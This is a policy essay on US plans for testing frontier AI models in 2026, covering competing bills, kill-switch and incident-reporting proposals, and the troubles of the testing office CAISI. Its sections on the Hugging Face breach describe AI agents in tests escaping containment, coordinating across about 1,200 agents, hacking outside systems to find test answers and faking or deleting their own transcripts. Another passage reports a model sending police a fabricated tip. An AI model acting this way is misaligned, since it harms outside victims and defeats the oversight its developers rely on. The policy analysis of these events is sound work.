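Export controls are also a clumsy way to stop a model. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, so a developer that could check nationality could have kept selling to Americans, including criminals. As Forrest pointed out, action after release will not always work, especially with open models. Anthropic could switch Fable 5 off only because the model ran on computers the company controlled.

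### Five plans for a legal duty

By mid-November members of Congress and Anthropic had put forward several quite different plans, all of which people tend to call "mandatory".

| Plan | Who examines the model | Fixed wait before release | Who can stop it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | NSA, through recommendations the developer must generally follow | In House committees |
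| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers with a federal licence | None | Commerce secretary, by emergency order | In House committees |
| Senate draft | In dispute | Not settled | The government; the company can go to court | No published text |
| Cantwell framework | Government and private testers | Not settled | Not settled | Principles only |
| Anthropic's draft | Private evaluators that register with Commerce | None | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Private draft |

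The American AI Security Act is the only one of the five known to make developers wait for a government examination. They would have to give the NSA the model and information about its training, safety tests and release plans. The NSA would test for more than the June order does, looking for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Pentagon, the NSA and others, MeriTalk reported. Developers would have to return after any "substantial modification" of a released model. Because they update their models constantly, how often they had to return would depend on how Commerce defined that phrase.

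The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, is mainly about how companies manage risk. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. The duties begin with models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's order, though officials could change that threshold. Large developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework. The very largest would also have to hire verifiers to continually assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. A new under secretary of commerce would license the verifiers.

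*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would also require companies to report incidents such as loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its own developer to escape monitoring. Companies would not have to report deception that testers deliberately provoke. Under the act, giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation does not count as deploying it, so a developer could use outside testers without triggering the duties that come with a release.

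The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or even internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). A rule that applies only at release would not have covered the OpenAI prototype that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, because OpenAI was still training it. The emergency power could cover such a model, but only if the secretary learnt of the danger in time.

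In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a "duty of care", a legal obligation to design products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. Under the bill, the government could block models it judged unsafe. Stan, relaying a Reuters report based on Senate aides and others close to the talks, wrote that the negotiators had not decided how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz has said he would like "independent judges".

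Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the same committee, is not part of those talks. On 7 October she published her own six-point framework, under which NIST would set standards and both government and private testers would examine models continuously. One of her committee's aides suggested in Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) that officials with security expertise would test whether a model can help design biological or nuclear weapons, while private testers might examine whether agents deceive their operators. The framework does not specify how the rules would be enforced, but the aide mentioned civil or criminal penalties. Cantwell matters more now that the Democrats have won the Senate, because she may chair the committee again.

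Anthropic's draft would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report serious incidents. Only the Commerce Department could intervene, and it would have to go through a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and meet a threshold of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Baker Botts adds that the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model.

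As Baker Botts summarises it, this draft would probably have prevented the order against Fable 5, because Commerce would have had to persuade a judge that a disputed jailbreak created a near-term risk of enormous harm. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales because of an official's letter, so it has an obvious interest in the clause. But the clause would protect its competitors equally, and a company can have good-faith reasons to want a court to review orders from a government that has called it a supply chain risk.

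An older Senate proposal, S. 2938, introduced in 2025, was much harsher than any of these. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced system until they complied with an Energy Department evaluation programme, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. A company that released a model 30 days early would owe at least $30 million. That is 6% of a year's income for a developer earning $500 million, but a much larger company might choose to pay the fine rather than wait.

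Several of the plans would override state laws, which could make companies more likely to support them and states less likely. The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Trahan's office (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to start again. The next Congress will probably be more supportive of safety rules, but Crowell & Moring expects divided government to make any law's scope and timing uncertain.

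### A model ready on 1 March

The practical differences are easiest to see with an imaginary model. Suppose a large American developer finishes the model on 1 March 2027, the model passes the NSA's threshold, and the developer hands it over that day, if at all. Suppose also that Congress has passed Gottheimer's bill in one scenario and Anthropic's draft in another.

| Rules | Earliest release | Release after the longest review | The government's powers if it finds a danger |
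|---|---|---|---|
| June order | 1 March, if the developer declines a review | 31 March, to trusted partners; the developer chooses the public date | Ask for changes or a delay; use other laws, such as export controls |
| American AI Security Act | 31 March, unless the NSA can finish early | 30 April, plus time to carry out recommendations | Make recommendations that the developer must generally carry out before release |
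| Anthropic's draft | 1 March | No waiting period | Ask a federal judge to halt the model |

Now suppose that on 20 March examiners find that the model can take over a hospital's network with little human help.

Under the June order, a developer that accepted a full review has not yet given the model to anyone outside the company and the government. Officials can share their findings with the company and ask it to wait. If it refuses, the testing scheme gives officials no power to stop the release, and they must look for another law, as Commerce did in June 2026. If the developer declined the review, the model has already been on sale for 19 days.

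Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA is still reviewing the model on 20 March. If the agency recommends stronger safeguards and the developer spends three weeks adding them after the review ends on 31 March, the developer can release the model on 21 April. If the NSA misses its deadline without extending it, the developer can release the model unchanged on 31 March. An upgraded version ready on 1 June might need another review, which could delay its release until 1 July.

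Under Anthropic's draft, the model has again been on sale for 19 days. If a registered evaluator judges the danger imminent, it must tell the Commerce Department by 23 March. The department then has to convince a judge, and it might succeed because an attack on a hospital could seriously injure more than 50 people. If the model could break into only a few small-town banks, the damage would probably be well under $1 billion, and the department would lose.

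A developer could avoid much of the delay by starting early. If it gave access on 30 January, as the June order allows, it could complete a 30-day review by 1 March. But officials would then be testing an unfinished model. The version of Mythos that UK AISI tested for its April report was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, and in a review that ends on launch day, officials could easily end up testing a weaker version than the one released.

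### Delay

A month's delay is a real but limited drawback. A 30-day delay would have used up about a seventh of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI estimated for Mythos, and a 60-day delay about two-sevenths.

Developers mind delays from testing much more when their competitors don't face them, as can happen under a voluntary scheme. A legal requirement removes this disadvantage of cooperating, at least among American developers. This seems a better argument for mandatory testing than the common one that companies are untrustworthy, because it applies even if every company wants its models tested.

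An American review delays American releases but does not apply to Chinese developers, who could use the time to catch up. Trump and his allies stress this drawback, and they are right that the review cannot make DeepSeek wait. But a developer can shorten the delay by improving its safeguards beforehand, and officials can shorten it by hiring more testers. Once a model is public, neither can do much about an attack that uses it.

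Delay can also harm defenders. A bank that wants to use a new model to find flaws in its own software would have to wait for the review like everyone else. The June order reduces this problem by letting trusted partners use the model before the public can. The American AI Security Act requires a review before "initial release", and Congress would be wise to say whether giving a hospital or bank early access to fix its software counts as a release.

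### Testers and money

A mandatory review needs far more staff than a voluntary one, because officials cannot choose which models to examine. Neil Chilson counted six models in three months. If each had needed a 30-day review, the NSA would have been reviewing two models at a time on average, or four if it had used every extension. Updates would add to that. UK AISI's most intensive tests take long enough that even two models at once could strain a small team.

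Gottheimer has asked Congress for more staff and money for CISA. On 12 November, Senate appropriators proposed about $2.68 billion for the agency, $77 million more than the year before. They want more than $60 million to fill critical positions and at least $5 million to test government systems with AI and defend them. The money would help hospitals and local governments repair their networks, but CISA's new staff would not carry out the reviews, which Gottheimer's bill assigns to the NSA.

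The bill's deadline protects developers from an agency that delays acting on an application, which is a common and reasonable fear about licensing. But it also makes staffing crucial, because a short-staffed agency would let dangerous models through by default. Congress could instead let the NSA extend a review when early tests showed something alarming, and clear other models quickly. UK AISI's tiers work roughly this way.

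The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft propose spreading the work to private verifiers, which can hire faster than the government and offer higher salaries. However, verifiers will have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Requiring verifiers to hold a federal licence helps only if officials are willing to withdraw it.

### Going to court

A company may challenge almost any rule that stops it from selling a product, and the plans differ on whether the model can be sold during the challenge. In the Senate draft, the government blocks the model and the company sues, so the model presumably stays off the market unless a judge steps in quickly. In Anthropic's draft, the government sues first, so the model stays on sale until a judge halts it. The difference would matter a great deal in the first few weeks, when a new model is most valuable to its developer and the people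 who have to defend against it are still unfamiliar with it.

The June directive shows how a government can get its way without going to court. Anthropic was already challenging the Pentagon's supply chain label in court, but it got Fable 5 back in 18 days by negotiating. A developer that loses money every day has good reason to accept an official's terms even if it expects to win a lawsuit. Courts could therefore restrain officials less than Anthropic assumes in its draft, unless Congress also closes the other routes open to officials, which the draft is meant to do.

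Secret tests make a legal challenge even harder. Ropes & Gray warned that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the NSA's threshold, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria. This is tolerable in a voluntary scheme because the company can withdraw. Under a mandatory scheme, the government would be blocking a sale based on evidence the developer might not be allowed to see. Congress could give judges access to the secret results, as it has done in other national security cases, or let an expert with a security clearance act for the developer.

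### Compulsion through government purchasing

A voluntary review could become mandatory without a new law if the government bought only from companies that accept it. Agencies would first require a review for the models they use. Their contractors would then have to use the same models, and private customers would start to treat the review as a sign of quality. Eventually, a developer that refused would lose so much business that it would have no real choice.

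Ropes & Gray thinks voluntary testing could become expected in practice, because voluntary schemes with many participants "have a tendency to harden into de facto standards of care". The firm cites California, where Governor Newsom ordered a certification scheme for companies that sell AI to the state. The scheme applies only to those vendors, but standards written for one purpose can quickly shape what other buyers expect.

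There is better evidence that the government has power as a customer than that it can change a developer's mind. CNN reported that the Pentagon's label barred the military and the organisations that work with it from using Anthropic's products. This was about as much pressure as a buyer can apply, but Anthropic still refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and went to court. Companies with many other customers can evidently bear the loss of this business, at least for a while.

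The testing section of the June order also does not make government purchases depend on a review. The Pentagon framework that officials discussed in April comes closer, because it would have tested models before agencies used them, but it is unclear whether officials adopted it. So far, export controls and direct requests from the White House have done much more than purchasing to make voluntary testing feel compulsory.

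Unlike those methods, purchasing normally requires the government to tell developers what it wants. A published contract condition would give them clearer notice than a letter from the commerce secretary three days after launch. But it would work mainly on companies that want government business. A developer that gives its model away or sells only to private customers could ignore it. Of these tools, only a legal duty would bind such a developer before release.

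## Whether tests prompted by one danger catch the next

Even a law requiring developers to submit models before release would have missed the best-known AI incident of summer 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The most capable model involved was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so it would not have undergone a release review.

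The incident supports the worry that rules made after an alarm focus too narrowly on the danger that caused it. Officials write such rules with one case in mind and give the work to the agencies that handled it. Mythos alarmed Washington because it could hack, and testing under the June order covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a dangerous biological virus but was mediocre at attacking computers would fall below the NSA's threshold, so the order would give officials no early access to it.

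CAISI's agreements, which the June order left in place, partly fill this gap because they also cover chemical and biological dangers. But a government with few testers will probably prioritise the danger that the president has signed an order about.

Rules prompted by alarm over new models are not always narrow. President Biden's 2023 executive order followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and it listed biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The two releases had shown broad ability but no single obvious danger, so the drafters had no one case to base the order on.

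### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models attack software. To measure their full ability, it had made the models less likely to refuse and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. The models ran as agents, working through many steps on their own, and were supposed to stay in an isolated system. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that they had instead reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack the week before.

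About 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart, and about 700 joined the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. The figures come from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that OpenAI asked to investigate. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that their researchers worked at OpenAI for six days. The groups published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. OpenAI had asked them to examine only events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

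The known damage was modest. Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models* reported that the agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but that Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models. OpenAI also found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services.

The order's tests measure hacking, which is the relevant ability in this case. Such a test would very likely have put both models above any sensible threshold, and OpenAI pointed out that UK AISI had already found models such as GPT-5.6 Sol increasingly able to sustain long, complex attacks. But a capability evaluation measures what a model can do when asked, and nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face. According to the Greek news site Newsbeast, many of the agents acknowledged in their messages that the attack went beyond the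 test, but with few exceptions they took part anyway.

The voluntary framework also came too late, since the White House did not finish it until August. Even if it had been ready, a review would have depended on OpenAI asking for one. The review is also tied to when a model goes to trusted partners, and a research prototype may never go to any.

The breach also exposes a risk in government testing. CAISI and UK AISI ask developers for models with their safeguards removed, for the same good reason OpenAI had. The more dangers they test for, the more often they will run very capable models without safeguards, and they need to contain those models at least as well as the companies do.

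### The other incidents of the summer

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* explains that a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left the test machines connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The models may therefore have attacked real targets that they had every reason to think were simulated. No test of the models would have caught this human error in the test setup.

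The TechRadar article, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts about 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. In each, an agent took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, and about half affected an outside party. The author thinks the true total is probably over 80, though he has a commercial interest in the subject.

Some of the companies took a long time to notice or report what their agents had done. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and nobody detected it for 72 days. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 84 days after it happened. Reviews under the June order last at most 30 days, so even an examiner who was present during an incident could have left before anyone discovered it.

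### What Washington proposed next

By late November none of the main American measures, whether in force or still pending, would clearly have made OpenAI stop the test.

| Measure | Dangers covered | Stage covered | Would it have covered the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Hacking | Before trusted partners receive the model | No, unless OpenAI had asked for a review |
| CAISI's agreements | Frontier capabilities in general | Before and after release | Probably not, since they provide for CAISI's tests and not for supervision of OpenAI's |
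| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Loss of control, sabotage, concealment, large-scale harm | While a large company sells access to the system | Probably not |
| FRONTIER Act's emergency power (bill) | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Development, internal use and deployment | Only if the commerce secretary had learnt of it in time |
| October incident practices | Uninstructed actions that break an operator's controls | Mainly training and evaluation | Yes, but OpenAI could have ignored them |

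The AI Kill Switch Act looks most like a direct answer to the Hugging Face breach. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down, and the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency. The sponsors said it "addresses the problems" caused by the breach and by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

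The bill's wording does not support the first half of that claim. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the department's emergency power applies only after a "covered incident", which must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The agents at Hugging Face were taking a structured test. A lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as work in "a controlled environment", which the agents had left. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown would rely on those words.

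Without this exclusion, the breach would match the bill's definitions fairly well. Those definitions cover an agent that pursues a goal its developer did not intend, or that hides its actions from a monitoring system, even if nobody dies and the damage is small. METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts.

The exclusion is probably due to when staff wrote the bill. The copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible for the breach. The sponsors already had a shutdown bill, and the breach gave them a reason to introduce it, which is how John Kingdon thought most proposals reach the agenda. A bill written before the event that makes it popular can be introduced quickly, but it may not address what happened.

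The bill has other limits. It covers a system only if training it used more than $100 million worth of computing, and only if the company operating it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means the particular model, a model that went on sale in March 2027 would not be covered until 2028, because it would have earned nothing in 2026. If it means the company's AI products in general, the law would apply at once. CISA, which would write the rules, could settle the question.

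The bill is much stricter once it applies. A company that defied an emergency order could owe $20 million a day. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the department didn't respond within five days, the request would count as refused, and the company could then go to a federal appeals court. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to go to court first.

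Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January. House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so he will help set the agenda if the bill has to be reintroduced in the next Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

### The October practices

On 16 October NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and evaluate AI agents. These fit the breach much more closely. They concern "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

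According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the law usually treats the computer system as the victim of a cybersecurity incident, but in a control incident the AI system is the source. The definition excludes actions that an outsider causes by feeding an agent hidden instructions, because the agencies treat those actions as instructed.

The practices cover incidents from preparation to public reporting. Companies should give agents only the access their task requires, and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the controls. They should watch for agents outside their permitted area, shut them down, preserve the evidence, and check that the controls work before restarting anything. They should also tell the affected organisations, and voluntarily report incidents and near-misses to CAISI and the NSA.

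The Vanguard USA reported that the agencies aimed the practices particularly at unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The agents at Hugging Face fit that description almost exactly, so here the government did learn from the new danger. It had also prepared for AI incidents. The AI Action Plan had asked for guidance on them in July 2025, and NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, two months before the breach. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) had already urged governments to plan for AI systems that escape human oversight when Trump signed an order limited to the earlier danger.

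A company may ignore the practices, which is their obvious weakness. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect courts and insurers to use them to judge whether a developer acted reasonably, which would give companies some reason to follow them. Mitiga's co-founder objects that the document is written for developers and offers little to the organisations their agents break into. Under the practices, developers should notify victims, but advice to developers on preventing attacks doesn't help those organisations prepare for them.

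Congress is considering mandatory reporting. A Senate bill would require the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report security incidents within 72 hours. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days, which seems long when the model may still be running. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), dated 25 June, also predates the breach.

### Review before training continues

A review during training could have found the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that the behaviour had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months before the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed or did not act on several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments.

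The October practices contain a mild form of such a review. Under them, a company should assess the risks before it begins a training run or an evaluation, and start or resume only if its senior leaders are satisfied. One assessment may cover several runs. Outside auditors should examine the controls, but the decision stays with executives, who also want the model finished. Leaders do sometimes accept delays. OpenAI slowed its frontier development after the breach, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), though only after agents had attacked another company.

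METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the access they would need: the models, to try to reproduce the behaviour; complete records of what the agents did; interviews with staff; and tools to search the training data for similar incidents. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. A narrower first inquiry could give the public the basic facts sooner.

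After a serious incident, officials could require a developer to pause the affected training run until outside investigators had reported. This would be far easier to run than a standing review of every model in training, because it would need examiners only occasionally. Developers constantly change unfinished models and abandon many of them, so a government that wanted to approve each stage would need examiners inside every large company.

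An investigation would still depend on someone noticing and reporting the incident, and finding the cause might not be enough to fix the problem. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, investigators need to examine how a company trains its models as well as how it contains them.

### Open-weight models

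The Kill Switch Act would do little about open-weight models. It covers a company only if the company operates a system and lets others use that system through a hosted service or something similar. A developer that only publishes the weights does neither. When the department updates the definitions, it could consider how a company makes its weights available, but it could not shut down copies on other people's computers.

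In *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu argued on 6 August that the matter was urgent because "advanced closed-weight models" were already hacking other companies without authorisation. This is a fair reason to pass a law about closed models first, but it is also cause for worry about open models, which may later acquire the same abilities and which nobody will be able to recall.

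Testing before release therefore has to be harsher for an open model than for a closed one. Anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing harmful requests, so testers learn little about how people will use it by testing its safeguards. They need to measure what the model can do after someone has removed those safeguards. If the result is alarming, the 30-day period in the June order would be the last chance to warn hospitals and banks before the weights become public.

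Restricting open models takes tools away from defenders. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the breach, Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack and was reconstructing it with its own open-source models, so it did not have to ask OpenAI, whose agents had attacked it, for help. A rule that kept strong open models off the market would deny other victims that option.

### Models that change after testing

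A test result applies to one version of a model. Developers retrain models after release, give them new tools and let them work for longer, and each change can add abilities that testers never saw. UK AISI's two sets of results for Mythos differed partly for this reason.

Under older NSA guidance, organisations that use AI should run a full evaluation when they move to a new version of a model, before putting it back into service, according to Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems*. But frontier developers update their models too often for the government to repeat a 30-day review every time. A short automated test could instead check whether a new version has gained much hacking ability, and only a large gain would lead to a full review, as in UK AISI's tiers.

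Changes that other people make to a model are harder to deal with. The American AI Security Act would send developers back to the NSA for review after a "substantial modification", but a stranger who retrains an open model is unlikely to ask for one. S. 2938, a U.S. Senate bill from 2025, would count anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer. That could cover a company that retrains and sells somebody else's model, but the rule would be almost impossible to enforce against an anonymous user or a foreign intelligence service.

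### The case for a narrow test

A narrow test that officials run is more useful than a broad one they don't. Biden's order covered many more dangers than Trump's June order, but its reporting clause gave government testers no access to any model. Hacking is also easier to test for than biological danger. Trump nearly abandoned his order over the length of the review, so a version that also covered biology and unreleased prototypes might well have failed.

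This is a good argument for starting with hacking, but it depends on officials widening the scope later. Their record since June is mixed. NIST plans to update its main guidance on incidents to cover attacks on AI systems, and may add a second part on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Gottheimer's bill would extend the NSA's review to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. But the guidance is voluntary, the bill is not law, and by late November nobody had announced that the order's own test would cover anything besides hacking.

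States could cover some of what federal rules leave out, if Congress lets them. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would override many state rules, but on 19 November Representative Lori Trahan outlined a version that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal rule. Under that version, a state legislature such as California's or New York's could respond to a new danger without waiting for Congress.

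The easiest improvement would be to extend the tests that governments already run. When testers tell an agent to attack a simulated network, they could place other systems within its reach, tell it to leave them alone, and count how often it attacks them anyway. This would take little extra time and no knowledge of biology. It would measure the behaviour that caused the trouble at Hugging Face, at least in models that did not recognise the exercise as a test. To catch this behaviour in a prototype like OpenAI's, testers would also need access to it before the company began its own experiments.

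## Whether testing arrangements outlast the alarm that created them

CAISI kept testing models for more than a year under an administration that disliked its original purpose. Its worst troubles began in April 2026, just after some senior officials had decided, because of Mythos, that testing mattered. This timing suggests that neglect is not the main threat to a testing office.

### The order went and the office stayed

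President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He called it "harmful" and said it imposed "radical left-wing ideas" on AI development, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*.

Revoking the order ended large developers' duty to report their safety tests to the government. That duty had lasted about a year, since officials only began to implement it in late January 2024 (Boak, 2024, *AI companies will need to start reporting their safety tests*). But the US AI Safety Institute and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued, because neither depended on the order.

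The institute was still in a weak position. It had no part in the Paris summit where Vice President Vance mocked "hand-wringing" about safety. In May 2025, Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported that an early draft of the announcement gave the agency largely the same responsibilities under a new name. The name Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June left out "safety", and the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science".

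The rebrand changed the institute's name more than its work. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists some new tasks, such as looking for backdoors in foreign AI systems. But CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and its tests for national security risks, and it stayed inside NIST. Some senior staff also stayed. Cooper's *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (2024) reports that the Biden administration appointed Paul Christiano head of AI safety in April 2024. He still held that post in July 2026.

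The renaming probably helped the office survive. It let Lutnick say he had got rid of a Biden policy while keeping the staff who knew how to run the tests, who were also useful for measuring China's progress. By May 2026 they had completed more than 40 evaluations, but that total includes work from the Biden years, and the department did not say how many came after the change of president.

### Trouble at the height of the alarm

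Collin Burns was CAISI's director for four days in April 2026. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, Tom's Hardware reported. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) cites sources who said the department had picked someone else while Burns was still being brought on board. People familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that the White House had abruptly asked him to resign.

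His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July after three months. The department said it had always meant his appointment to be temporary and that it expected to name a new director within weeks, according to Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026). It had not named one by 8 November, and Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was also running CAISI.

In early June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put Trump's new order into effect. The Journal's account, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, also helps explain why NIST took down its announcement of the three May agreements. White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they finished the order. Some officials resented Cairncross because they thought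 the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

At least one senator had asked about the missing reports before August, when the Associated Press says Congress raised questions about them. On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican, urged Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that publishing findings helps other researchers and warns businesses about unsafe Chinese models.

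In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the loss of two directors, the deleted announcement and the blocked reports. He also complained that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship. Trump's own AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to study both and publish "as appropriate".

CAISI did publish some results after the halt. On 8 July it completed an evaluation of a Chinese open-weight model, published as NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed on 23 July. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, took over the simulated company network "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

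So the halt was selective, at least in July. Both evaluations were of Chinese models, and used American models to measure how far behind the Chinese ones were. That comparison is useful, but most American hospitals and banks also need to know about the American models that they and their attackers are likely to use. An office that publishes only the weaknesses of foreign products will also find it harder to convince people it is impartial.

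Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concluded that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the Commerce Department order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the order, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But the outcome depended on people with access to the president, and nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

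In 2025 few powerful people cared who tested AI models, so a small office in a standards agency could do it with little interference. After Mythos, the White House, the Treasury and the NSA all wanted a role. An alarm can therefore strengthen a government's commitment to testing while weakening the people already doing it.

### Ten million dollars

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Transformer puts CAISI's total this year at about $15 million because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. UK AISI's budget is almost six times that total. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

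A third of CAISI's funding this year comes from a loan that will run out. Its regular allocation is a tenth of what Anthropic committed in usage credits for Project Glasswing.

UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which seems to help it find more weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic's published documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is suggestive but not conclusive, since CAISI is under orders not to publish and may also have asked developers to keep its findings private.

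Money and Burns's experience are both obstacles to hiring. A researcher at an AI company who is offered the director's job now knows that Burns gave up his shares to take it and lost it within a week.

### A new name and a new chain of command

In September Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order did not change existing regulations, contracts or grants, according to Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST says its seventeen tasks under the AI Action Plan still apply and that leading companies still work with it voluntarily before deploying their most capable models.

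A change in who supervises the staff matters more. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI about six months earlier, according to a senior official in his department.

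On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had become more directly involved. Two former officials said that CAISI staff had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which the article did not name. This reporting line may be the arrangement described in October or a looser version of it. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

Critics see this as a loss of independence. They fear that political appointees will shape decisions on threats from hacking to biological weapons, and will soften or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others think a neglected office could gain prominence, and perhaps funding, by working closer to the president.

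CAISI belongs to a department whose secretary serves the president, and the White House could already remove its director, so it never had the independence of a court. But it could test models and publish the results without asking the White House each time. It lost much of that freedom in June, five months before the Associated Press report, on the instructions of one of the two men who were to supervise its senior staff.

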